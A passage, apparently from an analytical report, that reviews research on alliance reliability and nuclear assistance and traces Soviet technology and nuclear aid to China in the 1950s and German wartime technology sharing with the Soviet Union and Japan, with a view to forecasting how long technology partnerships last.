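Leeds counts an ally as reliable if it keeps the promise in the treaty, while Gartzke and Gleditsch look at whether it joins the fight. Democracies tend to promise less. Treaties between them more often require only consultation, and their defence pacts more often limit the circumstances in which members must fight. A state can keep such a promise without fighting, so both findings could be correct. For a technology partnership, Leeds's narrower question of whether a state does what it agreed to do seems the better guide.

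Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, attribute democracies' greater reliability as allies to geography. Many democracies are in regions that have settled their territorial disputes, especially Western Europe, so they seldom have to honour a dangerous commitment. Authoritarian states more often have unresolved disputes with their neighbours. After accounting for how dangerous each state's surroundings were, Nieman and Gibler found that democracies were no more reliable than other states. They point out that shared democracy did not stop France from abandoning Czechoslovakia in 1938. If they are right, a partnership between China and Russia should depend less on the two regimes than on how threatened each feels and how much each would have to sacrifice to help the other.

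*Democracy, Political Similarity, and International Alliances, 1816-1992* (Lai and Reiter, 2000) examined every pair of states in that period. It found that after 1945, states with similar political systems were more likely to ally, but two democracies were no more likely to do so than two autocracies. Threat, distance and a common culture also affected the odds, while trade did not. The study does not measure how long alliances last. It also gives large alliances a lot of weight, since an alliance of ten states counts as forty-five allied pairs. Much of the pattern after 1945 may therefore reflect the two Cold War blocs.

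Most of these studies group all authoritarian states together or score them on one scale from autocracy to democracy, so they cannot show whether one-party states are better partners than personalist ones, as Weeks's research on audience costs would suggest.

Breaking an alliance may not do much harm to a state's chances of forming new ones. The political scientist Douglas Gibler found that leaders who broke alliances had more trouble forming new ones. But Kimball and Alatassi looked at 60 states whose earlier alliances had ended before 1950, and of the 18 that had violated an alliance, 17 formed another after 1949, compared with 31 of the 42 that had not. This count does not adjust for power, and powerful states are both more likely to break alliances and more attractive as allies. Still, it suggests that violating an alliance seldom leaves a state without partners.

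### Who shares nuclear technology

Matthew Kroenig's 2009 article *Exporting the Bomb* is the closest thing in this literature to a statistical study of sharing dangerous technology. Kroenig compiled a dataset of "sensitive nuclear assistance" between 1951 and 2000. It includes cases in which a government helped another state design or build a bomb, gave it a significant amount of weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, or helped it build a plant for making them. It excludes help with ordinary civilian reactors. Kroenig then compared the cases in which capable suppliers gave sensitive assistance with the many more in which they did not.

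When a state gets the bomb, the countries that could otherwise invade or threaten it lose the most, because it can now deter them. Distant or weaker countries have less to lose. Kroenig found that suppliers were less likely to help countries over which they could project military power. They were more likely to help if they shared an enemy with the recipient or did not depend on a superpower that could punish them. He found no support in the data for economic motives. France's help for Israel in the late 1950s and the 1960s matches the pattern, because France could not easily have coerced Israel and both regarded Nasser's Egypt as an enemy.

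In the terms of the sharing model, Kroenig's work suggests that L depends on geography and military reach, and that a common enemy raises B. A supplier's trust in its partner matters less than one might expect. The same reasoning implies that powerful neighbours should be unwilling to share their most dangerous technology with each other. Soviet nuclear aid to China fits this poorly, because the Soviet army could reach China more easily than almost any other country. Moscow stopped the aid within a few years, which fits the argument better.

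Critics have questioned both Kroenig's data and his criteria for which cases to include. There are little more than a dozen cases of sensitive assistance in five decades, so classifying a few of them differently could change the results. Pakistan's transfers to Iran, Libya and North Korea are especially contentious, because historians disagree about how far the engineer A. Q. Khan acted on the state's behalf. Some secret transfers have presumably never come to light.

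In *Spreading Temptation*, also from 2009, Matthew Fuhrmann argued that ordinary civilian nuclear cooperation also makes recipients more likely to pursue weapons and to get them. If so, a dataset that covers only the most sensitive transfers leaves out much of the relevant assistance. Alexander Montgomery's *Stop Helping Me* (2013) challenged the assumption that assistance always benefits the recipient. Recipients can lose years trying to master foreign equipment, a problem Chinese engineers had with the Spey engine. Both criticisms concern the effects of the transfers more than suppliers' motives, so Kroenig's account of those motives may still hold. But his account is little help in estimating how long alliances last, because a supplier can finish its work in a few years and the recipient keeps the knowledge for good.

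### Treaties without technology, and technology without treaties

When governments say nothing about an old treaty, Leeds and Savun generally count it as still in force, unless it has expired, a member has clearly violated it, or the members have broken off diplomatic relations or signed a replacement. They also accept governments' statements that an alliance continues despite signs of trouble. For example, Kenya took no active part when Ethiopia fought Somalia in 1977 and 1978, but Kenya and Ethiopia reaffirmed their defence pact afterwards, so the alliance continues in the data.

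Dating an alliance by its treaty makes sense for studying treaties, but it hides the end of practical cooperation. The Soviet Union and China signed a thirty-year alliance in 1950. Soviet advisers left after ten years and the two armies fought on their border in 1969, but neither government formally ended the treaty before it expired in 1980. A forecaster who used the treaty's dates would conclude that the partnership lasted three times as long as it actually served as a channel for technology. Termination rates based on treaties are therefore likely to be too low for partnerships that depend on a steady flow of equipment and know-how.

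Many important transfers don't appear in the alliance data. France had no defence treaty with Israel when it helped with the reactor at Dimona, and China had none with Pakistan when it assisted Pakistan's bomb programme in the 1980s. It is unclear which way this omission biases the rates. Partnerships without a treaty may be more fragile, but they also avoid disputes over a promise to fight, and they can shrink and grow again without anyone renouncing a treaty.

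Governments also tend to sign treaties with states that they expect to keep them, so actual alliances probably survive at a higher rate than alliances between randomly paired states would. Some states do ally with unreliable partners, and *International Reputation and Alliance Portfolios* suggests that they limit the risk by placing such partners in larger alliances and signing extra pacts with others. A state that doubts its partner can also promise less, or promise it for a shorter time, so a record of kept promises may reflect how little the states had agreed to do.

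For an alliance that doesn't yet exist, the survival rate has to be multiplied by the chance that the alliance forms. If a group of states has a 30% chance of forming a bloc soon, and blocs of that kind have a 60% chance of lasting ten years, the chance that the bloc forms and lasts that long is 18%. Using the 60% alone would more than triple the estimate. Alliance data contain only treaties that states signed, so the chance of forming a bloc has to come from other evidence.

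## The Soviet Union and China, 1950–1960

Soviet help to China in the 1950s is probably the best-documented technology partnership between two authoritarian states. Historians have worked through Chinese and Russian archives and interviewed participants, so they can often compare what the Soviet Union promised with what it delivered. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) does this for China's nuclear programme, where the Soviet leaders ran the greatest risk.

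Before the archives opened, outsiders depended on what the two governments chose to reveal. In August 1963, days after Moscow signed a test ban treaty with the United States and Britain, the Chinese government announced that the Soviet Union had promised it a sample atomic bomb in 1957 and had broken the promise in 1959. *Moscow and Arms Control* (Clemens, 1965) doubted that the promise had been so specific and suggested that the Soviet refusal to deliver the bomb might have violated only the spirit of the promise. Later evidence showed that the promise was as specific as the Chinese had claimed.

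### From a treaty to a research reactor

The Soviet Union and China signed a treaty of alliance on 14 February 1950. Each promised to help the other against an invader "with all means at its disposal", which Soviet diplomats meant as a hint at nuclear weapons. Stalin was willing to protect China with Soviet bombs but not to help it build its own. According to the memoirs of his envoy, he refused to let a Chinese delegation tour nuclear sites in 1949 and had them shown a film instead. Mao Zedong, China's leader, watched a film of the first Soviet nuclear test in Moscow the next year. Shen and Xia argue that watching the test film made Mao more determined to have a Chinese bomb.

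Civilian industry got far more help. *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) describes the "156 Projects", large industrial complexes, nearly all in heavy industry, that the two governments agreed on between 1952 and 1957. The final number was 139, and their total value equalled about 45% of China's GDP in 1949. The Soviet Union lent China $300 million, a tenth of what the Chinese had asked for, and charged world prices for the machinery. Each complex copied Soviet factories, and Soviet experts were supposed to stay for about three years to train Chinese engineers, supervisors and technicians.

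Nuclear help began after Stalin's death. When Khrushchev visited Beijing in October 1954, Mao told him that China was interested in nuclear weapons and hoped for Soviet help. This surprised Khrushchev, who replied that Soviet protection was enough and that China should spend its money on economic growth. But he offered to help build a small research reactor.

Soviet officials had been considering something similar for months. Ichikawa's *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"* (2019) examines two letters, published in Russia in 2013, from Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, and senior managers of the nuclear industry. In April 1954 Kurchatov and his minister proposed sending China a reactor, two particle accelerators and the materials to run them. They saw this as an answer to American nuclear cooperation with Western Europe and called it only a first step. Ichikawa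 suspects that Soviet scientists, whom the Cold War had cut off from Western research, also wanted contact with Chinese physicists, several of whom had recently worked in the West.

In January 1955 the Soviet government publicly offered reactors and accelerators to China and several Eastern European countries. An agreement in April promised China a heavy-water research reactor and a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. In March 1956 eleven communist countries founded a joint research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, with the Soviet Union paying half the costs and China a fifth. That August the Soviet Union agreed to help build a wider nuclear industry in China. Soviet geologists also helped China look for uranium, and China agreed to sell the surplus to the Soviet Union. All of this was officially for peaceful purposes, but two days before the Soviet offer of January 1955, the Chinese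 leadership had secretly approved a nuclear weapons programme, and Mao accepted the reactor as a step towards it.

### Missiles and the promise of a bomb

Soviet leaders were more cautious about missiles, which had no peaceful use that could disguise the transfer. When China asked for comprehensive help in August 1956, the Soviet Union offered little more than teaching materials and university places for fifty students. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of the missile programme, was "very disappointed". At the time, the Soviet Union was calling at the United Nations for an end to nuclear tests, and Shen and Xia think it feared that arming China would damage its case.

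The Soviet position softened after China helped Moscow handle the political crises in Poland and Hungary that October. In an agreement of 30 March 1957, the Soviet Union promised to send five specialists, train the fifty students and supply two samples of the R-1, a missile based on the German V-2. The Chinese still thought this was too little.

Three months later, several of Khrushchev's senior colleagues tried to remove him. He defeated them in June 1957 and immediately sent Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the leadership, to ask for Mao's support, which Mao gave. On 22 July the chief Soviet adviser in Beijing told Nie that Moscow was now willing to help China with modern weapons.

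The resulting agreement on defence technology, signed on 15 October 1957, went much further than anything before it. The Soviet Union promised to help China build an atomic industry that included weapons research, and to help design a test site. It also promised to supply uranium enrichment equipment, sample missiles, and a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints. The Soviet official who handled the draft told Nie that Moscow had never offered such an agreement before. A supplementary agreement in September 1958 set out the individual projects, which were to be finished in 1959 or 1960.

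In the Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*, the historian Austin Jersild introduces transcripts of meetings held in Moscow in the autumn of 1957. The delegates discussed poor blueprints, training, money and the weaknesses of Soviet technology, and hardly mentioned ideology. One officer from the Chinese General Staff told his hosts that the best solution would be a finished missile able to carry an atomic bomb. Jersild notes that Chinese officials increasingly praised self-reliance but often preferred to import ready-made products.

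### The letter of June 1959 and the recall of the experts

In April 1958 Khrushchev assured Zhou Enlai, China's premier, that the bomb model would arrive quickly. The Soviet side then asked China to build a special storeroom for it, and approved the storeroom only after the Chinese had tightened its security. In October the Soviet government again promised delivery. According to an account published in a Russian magazine in 1996, the model and its documents sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year, until a senior official in the nuclear ministry telephoned the Central Committee to ask what to do with them. Khrushchev called a special meeting and decided not to send the model.

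The Central Committee explained this in a letter dated 20 June 1959, which a Soviet diplomat handed to Zhou six days later. The full text is in the Wilson Center's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959). The Soviet leaders wrote that talks in Geneva on banning nuclear tests were close to success, and that the West might wreck them if it learned that China was getting a sample bomb. They added that China would need at least two years to produce the material for a bomb and would not need the design data until then. They promised that Soviet experts would keep helping to build the nuclear industry, and that Soviet weapons would protect the whole socialist camp in a war.

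The letter's wording only postponed the transfer, but Chinese leaders treated it as a broken promise. They later code-named their bomb project 596, after the letter's date, June 1959.

Other cooperation continued for a while. In February 1959 the Soviet Union had agreed to sell China five types of naval vessel and two types of missile, and to let it manufacture 51 types of naval equipment. In September it approved six more experts for Chinese defence research institutes. But after Khrushchev and Mao quarrelled in October, Soviet officials began to delay or refuse Chinese requests. In March 1960 the Soviet Union introduced new secrecy rules for its scientists working abroad. In June it recalled its experts from China's Institute of Atomic Energy, and in July it began to withdraw them from the whole country and stopped sending machinery. The last nuclear specialists had left by 23 August. They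 took important blueprints with them, though a few left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

Soviet help with nuclear weapons had lasted less than three years, and the promise of a sample bomb had held for only twenty months.

### What China received

The Soviet Union gave China much more than Russia later gave it with the Su-27. The table sorts the transfers by level.

| Level of transfer | What the Soviet Union promised | What arrived | What it withheld or left unfinished |
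|---|---|---|---|
| Finished goods | Research reactor and cyclotron, sample missiles, sample atomic bomb | Reactor and cyclotron (1958), R-2 missiles, anti-aircraft and anti-ship missiles | Sample bomb |
| Licensed assembly | Permission to make 51 types of naval equipment | Permits, soon followed by the break | Continuing help with production |
| Designs and production equipment | 139 industrial projects, 30 nuclear projects, design data for a bomb | Many working factories, nine finished nuclear projects, a nearly complete uranium enrichment plant | Bomb design data, most of the plutonium works, machinery for many steel plants |
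| Ability to design the next generation | Training for scientists and engineers | Teaching at Dubna, in Soviet universities and in China, with lectures on an early Soviet bomb | Newer bomb designs, nuclear submarine technology |

Soviet leaders closely controlled what their experts taught the Chinese, even when relations were good. The nuclear weapons specialists who lectured in Beijing in 1958 could each discuss only their own part of a 1951 bomb, and the leadership had rejected a proposal to share a more advanced one. A missile general who went to China in 1959 was ordered to lecture only on equipment that China already had. Many experts did not know exactly what they were allowed to share. A 1957 report to the Central Committee complained that some had become passive, or told the Chinese only what had already appeared in newspapers, for fear of punishment.

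The missiles that the Soviet Union supplied were also old. They were R-2s, an improved version of the V-2 that the Soviet army had already retired. But Qian Xuesen, the American-trained engineer who led China's missile research, told Chinese soldiers that learning on the R-2 would help them avoid mistakes. By July 1958, more than 1,300 of them had learned to work with it.

Accounts of how much technology the Soviet Union shared with China tend to suit the people who gave them. Khrushchev said in 1964 that he had kept no secrets from the Chinese, which Shen and Xia call an exaggeration. Nie complained that Moscow supplied only third-rate or outdated equipment to stay well ahead. China's official history of its nuclear industry stresses how incomplete the Soviet help was, but concedes that the enrichment plant at Lanzhou was basically complete when the help stopped. Ichikawa adds that Chinese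 enrichment equipment pictured in that history closely resembles a Soviet machine.

The growth in trained staff was at least as important as the equipment. When the Soviet physicist Evgeny Vorobyev arrived in May 1957 to advise the Institute of Physics in Beijing, it had about 60 nuclear physicists. When he left in November 1959, it had some 6,000 specialists, according to sources that include an interview with the institute's former head. That total must include many technicians and recent graduates, because nobody can train thousands of physicists in two and a half years. It is believable as a count of staff, because in April 1956 the Chinese leadership had ordered the transfer of about 10,000 people into atomic energy work, including some 2,500 new university graduates. The Soviet Union supplied teachers, and China supplied and paid for the students. Estimates of how many Soviet specialists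 worked on the nuclear programme range from 640 in Russian sources to more than 1,000 in the recollection of a Chinese vice minister.

### Why the Soviet leaders stopped

Shen and Xia argue that Khrushchev shared nuclear technology mainly to win Mao's political support. In 1954 he was competing to succeed Stalin, and in 1957 he had just survived an attempt to remove him. By 1959 he was secure and no longer needed Mao's support. In the sharing model, this means that much of the benefit B went to Khrushchev personally, while the loss L would fall on the Soviet state. Such a partnership can end when one leader's position at home improves, even if nothing has changed between the two countries.

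The evidence for this explanation is mostly timing. No document that Shen and Xia cite records an explicit bargain, and they present Khrushchev's personal role in the 1957 decision as a strong belief. In 1965, Clemens asked why Khrushchev would make such concessions after he had already beaten his rivals, and answered that he still needed China against Eastern European parties that wanted more independence. At a conference in Moscow in November 1957, Mao did champion the formula of a socialist camp headed by the Soviet Union. Ichikawa, citing a Russian author, dates the secret agreement on the bomb to May 1957. That would be before the attempt to remove Khrushchev, which would undermine the explanation. However, the Chinese records and the Chinese statement of 1963 both give 15 October.

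The argument is weaker for 1954. Kurchatov's letters show that Soviet officials wanted to send China a reactor as part of a wider policy, and the Soviet government made similar offers to Eastern European countries whose leaders could do much less for Khrushchev.

In the summer of 1958, without consulting Moscow, China began shelling Jinmen, an island off its coast held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. The attack gave Khrushchev a reason to fear the partnership, but he felt obliged to back China, and his government issued two public statements extending Soviet nuclear protection to it. He later complained to Mao in person that he did not know what his ally would do the next day. The former Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev wrote that Khrushchev stopped nuclear aid to China because he feared it would drag the Soviet Union into a war with the West, the risk Snyder called entrapment.

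China had also shelled Jinmen in September 1954, a month before Khrushchev offered the reactor. That crisis did not harm the partnership, perhaps because Khrushchev's domestic position made him need Mao more at the time. The Chinese leaders had also told Zhou to consult Moscow about Taiwan beforehand in 1954, which may also explain the difference. Soviet help continued for a time after the 1958 shelling began. The supplementary nuclear agreement dates from 29 September, in the middle of the crisis, and the Soviet government renewed its promise of the bomb model in October.

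A dispute over a captured missile made matters worse. During the crisis, Taiwanese aircraft fired American Sidewinder missiles, and one landed in China without exploding. Soviet advisers reported this to Moscow, which asked to examine the missile. The Chinese did not respond at first, and then said they were still studying it. They handed it over months later, badly reassembled and without its heat-seeking sensor. Khrushchev was so angry that he withdrew an offer of data on a newer Soviet missile, the R-12.

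The claim that this affair led Khrushchev to cancel the bomb model rests mainly on his memoirs, and he had good reason to blame the Chinese. His government also signed the naval agreement of February 1959 while he was still angry about the Sidewinder. The affair probably confirmed his doubts more than it created them. It was also one of the few times China had advanced technology that the Soviet Union wanted, and China kept the most valuable part, whether deliberately or carelessly.

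Soviet leaders gave the test-ban talks as their reason. The talks were more than a pretext, since a Chinese test could have ruined an agreement that Khrushchev wanted. Ivan Arkhipov, the chief Soviet adviser, recalled that China ignored a request in 1958 to support a ban on tests and on weapons production. When asked about nuclear proliferation the next year, the Chinese curtly answered that they expected Moscow to carry out its agreements. Still, Khrushchev had been pursuing a test ban for years while helping China. On 4 April 1958 he wrote to Zhou that the Soviet Union had stopped its own tests, and on 24 April he promised Zhou rapid delivery of the bomb model. By June 1959, however, the negotiators in Geneva had agreed on most of the text, so helping China now threatened a ban that Khrushchev might actually get.

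Clemens thought that China's hostility also made an accommodation with the West more attractive to Moscow. The two tendencies would have reinforced each other, with each Soviet move towards Washington making China more hostile and the next move easier.

Victor Gobarev offered a different explanation in a 1999 article that Shen and Xia set out to correct. He described Khrushchev as the last romantic believer in world socialist revolution, who shared nuclear technology because he regarded China as the Soviet Union's most important ally. In this account, Khrushchev stopped when he realised that Mao might one day turn the weapons on the Soviet Union. This resembles the fear in Fearon's argument that a stronger partner will become a threat. In Timerbaev's version, China was a reckless ally, and Khrushchev need not have expected it to attack.

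Shen and Xia's account of why the help began is more convincing. If Khrushchev had been a romantic, he would hardly have refused serious help with missiles in 1956 or limited his experts to an old bomb design in 1958. Gobarev's account also doesn't explain why Soviet policy changed so suddenly within weeks of the June 1957 crisis. Fear of entrapment fits the evidence on why the help ended better than fear of a Chinese attack does, because the quarrels of 1958 and 1959 were about Taiwan and the United States. But Gobarev may be partly right, since a leader can worry about both. After consulting his nuclear minister, Khrushchev concluded that if relations did not improve, China should master atomic technology "the later the better".

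The disagreement affects what forecasters should look for. If shared belief held the partnership together, ideological disputes could be warning signs. If a leader's need for support held it together, forecasters should ask what each leader gains at home from the partnership and how soon he could do without it.

### What the cut-off achieved

The withdrawal seriously damaged China's nuclear program. By September 1960 only nine of the 30 promised nuclear projects were complete, and nine others had to close for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Chinese engineers had not yet mastered the key technology and often had to start projects over. Builders had barely finished the foundations of the plutonium reactor. Ichikawa suggests that this delay is partly why China's first bomb used enriched uranium instead of plutonium.

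Zhou responded to the June 1959 letter within weeks, announcing in July that China would develop the bomb by itself within eight years. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that the nuclear ministry relied on China's own capabilities from the second half of 1959, before the experts had left. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018), the Lanzhou plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1964. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a little over five years after the letter.

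The length of the delay is uncertain. Soviet leaders estimated in their letter that China needed at least two more years to produce bomb material, so mid-1961 at the earliest. China took until January 1964, about two and a half years longer. If the Soviet leaders exaggerated how much work remained, as they had a motive to do, the true delay was longer. But they did not cause all of it. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced collectivisation and rapid industrial growth, caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and according to the museum's account, work at the weapons research base slowed drastically.

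China's success also depended on decisions made in Beijing. The article *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* credits steady party support, good organisation, and institutions that protected the programme from Mao's interference. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six nuclear agreements of the 1950s. These judgements are compatible, because Soviet help gave China an industry and a trained workforce, and the party kept both going after the help stopped.

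The steel industry is a better test of what remains after a supplier leaves, because so many plants were involved. The Soviet Union had planned to equip 304 steel plants and train their staff, but deliveries ran late. When Soviet help stopped in 1960, 98 plants had received both equipment and training, 91 had received only equipment, and 115 had received neither and were using old Chinese machinery. Giorcelli and Li compared the three groups over four decades using internal industry reports.

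Chance decided much of what Chinese steel plants learned from the Soviet Union. Plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all supposed to copy the same Soviet factory. A fire destroyed the furnace intended for Taiyuan, and the Soviet Union never replaced it. Baotou and Tangshan got their furnaces, but the Soviet instructors arrived late, partly because their translators were slow to learn Chinese, and they had visited only Baotou when the Soviet Union recalled them. An American observer who toured the plants in the early 1960s found systematic quality control and good steel at Baotou. Workers at Tangshan had the same modern equipment but copied Soviet designs without thinking, and they scrapped an enormous amount of steel.

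The same pattern appeared across the industry. For the first six years, plants that received only equipment did better than those that received nothing, but their advantage then declined and was no longer statistically significant after twenty years. Plants that also had training produced about 20% more than the equipment-only plants after twenty years and roughly 50% more after forty. In the 1960s and 1970s, when China had little contact with foreign industry, only the plants with training developed new processes and replaced their Soviet machines with modern ones.

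Plant managers had reasons to inflate their figures, though Giorcelli and Li argue that the internal reports were harder to falsify than published statistics. The three groups were similar before the Soviet transfers began, so it is unlikely that the better plants had received more help. If the findings carry over to the nuclear programme, the most lasting Soviet contribution was the teaching, which Moscow could not take back. Moscow could withhold equipment and blueprints more easily, and doing so delayed China.

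Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the refusal to send the bomb model a blunder, because it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left Moscow without any leverage over it.

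## Wartime sharing compared: Germany, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States

The break between Moscow and Beijing may not show that authoritarian states make poor technology partners, because democracies could have quarrelled over a bomb too. Statistical studies disagree about whether democracies are more reliable allies, and most of them count treaties, not technology. This section compares three pairs of states from the first half of the twentieth century. Germany shared military technology with the Soviet Union and later with Japan, and Britain shared its atomic research with the United States.

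### Germany and the Soviet Union: the secret schools, 1921–1933

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and barred Germany from making military aircraft, tanks and poison gas. Soviet Russia, ruined by civil war, needed capital and engineers. Both countries also wanted to get rid of Poland, which had gained land from each of them. In *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, the historian Ian Ona Johnson describes how this common interest brought together communist revolutionaries and aristocratic German officers. From 1921, German firms leased and modernised Soviet factories or sold them technical help. The Red Army's negotiators worked on 255 such agreements over twelve years.

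Many of the factories disappointed both sides. The aircraft maker Junkers lost so much money on its plant outside Moscow that its owner leaked the story to members of the German parliament. It reached the *Manchester Guardian* in December 1926, and the German government fell.

The joint military bases did better. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived at the airfield at Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow, according to *Sowing the Wind*, an earlier article by Johnson in War on the Rocks. Soviet airmen trained beside them and could study all the technology there. At Kama, a tank school near Kazan, more than 200 German and Soviet students learned to drive, command and maintain armoured vehicles, while engineers from Krupp and Daimler tested prototypes. At other sites, chemists from both countries tried out ways of spraying poison gas from aircraft.

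This transfer was close to the top of the four levels because engineers from both countries worked side by side on the next generation of weapons and could pass on tacit knowledge. A Soviet report credited Kama with ideas for the suspension, welded hulls and gun sights of several Soviet tanks. The Germans copied a Soviet three-man turret, which let crews fire faster. By 1931 German specialists were managing about half of the Soviet chemical weapons programme.

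Johnson estimates that on the eve of the Second World War most Soviet tank production depended on factories that German firms had built, managed or equipped. German influence on the tanks' design was smaller, since the two main Soviet light tanks of the 1930s were based on British and American models that Moscow had bought.

Neither partner was entirely open. The Soviet air force stole German blueprints when it thought the Germans were sharing too little. Both armies also feared publicity. German officers hid much of the work from their own government, and Soviet leaders did not want foreign communists to learn that the Red Army was training with men who had crushed revolutions in Germany.

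Hitler closed the German bases in the Soviet Union in 1933, after one more season of training. He hated communism, and he no longer needed to hide rearmament by doing it abroad. The army also already had the prototypes and trained officers it wanted. Soviet envoys offered several times between 1934 and 1938 to resume the partnership.

Germany was a democracy for almost all of this period, although its army ran the programme with little civilian supervision at first. After the scandals, the foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, approved an expansion. The cooperation stopped within a year of Germany becoming a dictatorship. The schools therefore can't show that two authoritarian states share technology easily, because they paired a one-party state with a democracy whose army was secretive.

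### Germany and the Soviet Union: weapons for oil and grain, 1939–1941

The partnership resumed in August 1939, when the two governments signed a credit agreement and, four days later, the pact that divided eastern Europe between them. A much larger trade agreement followed on 11 February 1940. According to a memorandum by the German negotiator Karl Schnurre, one of the Foreign Office papers in ibiblio's *Analytical List of Documents*, the Soviet Union would supply a million tons of grain, 900,000 tons of oil and half a million tons of iron ore in the first year, along with cotton, chrome, platinum and other materials. Germany would pay with machinery and weapons, and had 27 months to pay for 18 months of Soviet deliveries.

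The negotiators tried to limit the risk by having the two sides compare deliveries every six months. If one had fallen behind a fixed ratio, the other could suspend its own deliveries. Schnurre called the clause "annoying", but Stalin had taken it up personally and the Germans could not remove it. Fearon's argument suggests why the clause appealed to Stalin, since partners who distrust each other can keep trading if they trade in small amounts and stop when one falls short.

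The German list of military goods ran to 42 typed pages, according to Roger Moorhouse's *The Lützow and the Sinking of the Nazi-Soviet Pact* in History Today. It included Messerschmitt fighters, Junkers bombers and one fully equipped Panzer III tank. The most expensive item was the *Lützow*, an unfinished heavy cruiser. Hermann Göring asked for 152 million Reichsmarks, nearly twice what it had cost to build, and the two sides settled on 100 million. German tugs delivered the ship to Leningrad in the spring of 1940 without engines and with only two of its four main gun turrets. On paper, the agreement went beyond finished goods, because it also promised full drawings and trial results. Hitler also agreed to sell the plans of the battleship *Bismarck*.

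But Hitler refused to sell two other unfinished cruisers, and in November 1939 he ruled that Soviet visitors could see equipment already in regular use, but nothing secret or still in testing. The Soviet delegation therefore never saw the jet engines that Junkers was developing. At the Krupp works, its members found large parts of the workshops hidden behind tarpaulins. Germany also sold the Soviets ten Heinkel He 100 fighters, which it praised highly even though its own air force had rejected the aircraft.

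Some refusals were due to shortages rather than mistrust. Germany would not supply machine tools for making artillery ammunition because it did not have enough itself. When Soviet negotiators complained about the missing turrets, Krupp blamed the war and said that the German forces came first. Neither the Soviet delegation nor an outsider looking only at the deliveries could easily have told a shortage from an excuse.

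Soviet officials behaved no better. They charged up to 50% more than the standard price for oil and pushed the price of German coal so low that they could resell it to neighbouring countries at a profit. Soviet delegations snooped around German factories. According to Khrushchev's memoirs, Soviet intelligence tried to recruit the German admiral supervising work on the cruiser by photographing him with a young woman, but he did not care who knew.

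Historians disagree about whether Germany or the Soviet Union needed their trade more. Workers' Liberty's *Feeding the German Eagle* (2017), a review of Edward Ericson's book of the same name, quotes his judgement that without Soviet oil, grain, manganese and rubber Germany "barely could have attacked the Soviet Union". A summary of the book in the collections of the US Holocaust Memorial Museum likewise describes Stalin as the stronger bargainer. Moorhouse thinks Soviet negotiators overrated their position, because Romanian oil and Swedish iron ore soon far exceeded Soviet supplies. This weakens Ericson's claim about oil but not about rubber, which reached Germany from East Asia on Soviet railways.

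Hitler told his generals in July 1940, after the defeat of France, that he intended to attack the Soviet Union, and he ordered detailed preparations in December. Stalin, meanwhile, became more generous. Soviet deliveries lagged after a new agreement in January 1941 but then recovered, according to another of Schnurre's memoranda on ibiblio. In April the Soviet Union sent 208,000 tons of grain and 90,000 tons of oil. That was nearly double the average monthly oil delivery in the first quarter, if Schnurre's totals for the year run to the end of April. Schnurre wrote on 15 May, in a report on ibiblio, that Soviet deliveries were punctual, that Germany was behind with armaments, and that its air ministry would not release aircraft it had already sold. He did not expect the shortfall to cause trouble before August, because the Soviet Union had to deliver in advance until then.

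Germany invaded on 22 June, and that September the crew of the *Lützow* fired about 700 German shells at the German troops approaching Leningrad. Stalin's clause had protected him against late payment but not against a partner who never meant to pay. In the mid-1930s he had dismissed a warning from his intelligence service by asking how Hitler could fight a country to which he had lent so much. Schwendemann (1995), in *German-Soviet economic relations at the time of the Hitler-Stalin pact, 1939-1941*, offers the trade as a plausible reason why Stalin misread Hitler until the last hours. Forecasters who judge partnerships by the volume of trade could make the same mistake, because German-Soviet trade flourished in the months before the invasion.

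### Germany and Japan: licences, submarines and gold

Germany and Japan were allies in the strict sense, unlike Germany and the Soviet Union. Under the Tripartite Pact of September 1940, they and Italy had to help each other if a country not yet in the war attacked one of them. After Japan attacked the United States, they signed a military agreement calling for closer cooperation.

Much of the exchange was commercial. Japanese firms bought licences for German products, including an aircraft engine from Daimler-Benz. The Japanese army and navy distrusted each other so much that each had a manufacturer buy its own licence for this engine, and the factories struggled to make it reliable. In 1942 the German engineering group Lurgi sold Japan a licence to its patents for extracting oil and tar from coal, for a flat payment of about 800,000 Reichsmarks. These deals reached the second and third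 levels, licensed assembly and designs, but the two countries never set up anything like the schools at Lipetsk and Kama.

Disagreement over payment slowed technology sharing between Germany and Japan. German companies and ministries expected Japan to pay for licences and samples, and the two governments did not settle the terms for manufacturing each other's weapons until 1944. Japanese officers also turned down some of what Germany offered. They mostly ignored Paul Wenneker, the German naval attaché in Tokyo, when he tried to interest them in German submarine technology and tactics. Germany gave Japan two submarines to copy, but only one arrived, and Japanese engineers found it too complicated to mass-produce.

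Germany and Japan fought largely separate wars and had reason to distrust each other. In August 1939 Germany signed its pact with Stalin while Japanese troops were fighting the Red Army on the Mongolian border, and the Japanese prime minister resigned. In April 1941 Japan signed a neutrality pact with the Soviet Union, two months before Germany invaded it.

Distance became the greater obstacle after June 1941, when Germany invaded its Soviet partner and closed the rail route to Japan across Siberia. Schnurre had counted 4,000 tons of rubber arriving by that route in April alone. Cargo ships then tried to run the Allied blockade, with growing losses, until submarines replaced them.

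Japan sent five submarines to Europe on these missions, which the navy code-named Yanagi, or willow. Allied forces sank two before they arrived, including the *I-52*, which American aircraft sank in June 1944 with two tonnes of gold on board for buying German technology. The other three reached occupied France, but only the *I-8* made it home to Japan. The *I-30* struck a mine off Singapore in October 1942 while carrying plans for German radar. The *I-29* left France in 1944 with rocket and jet engines. A Japanese officer got off at Singapore with some of the drawings and flew to Tokyo, and an American submarine sank the *I-29* about two weeks later. The drawings helped engineers build a Japanese jet engine, and the aircraft that carried it first flew in August 1945, days before Japan surrendered.

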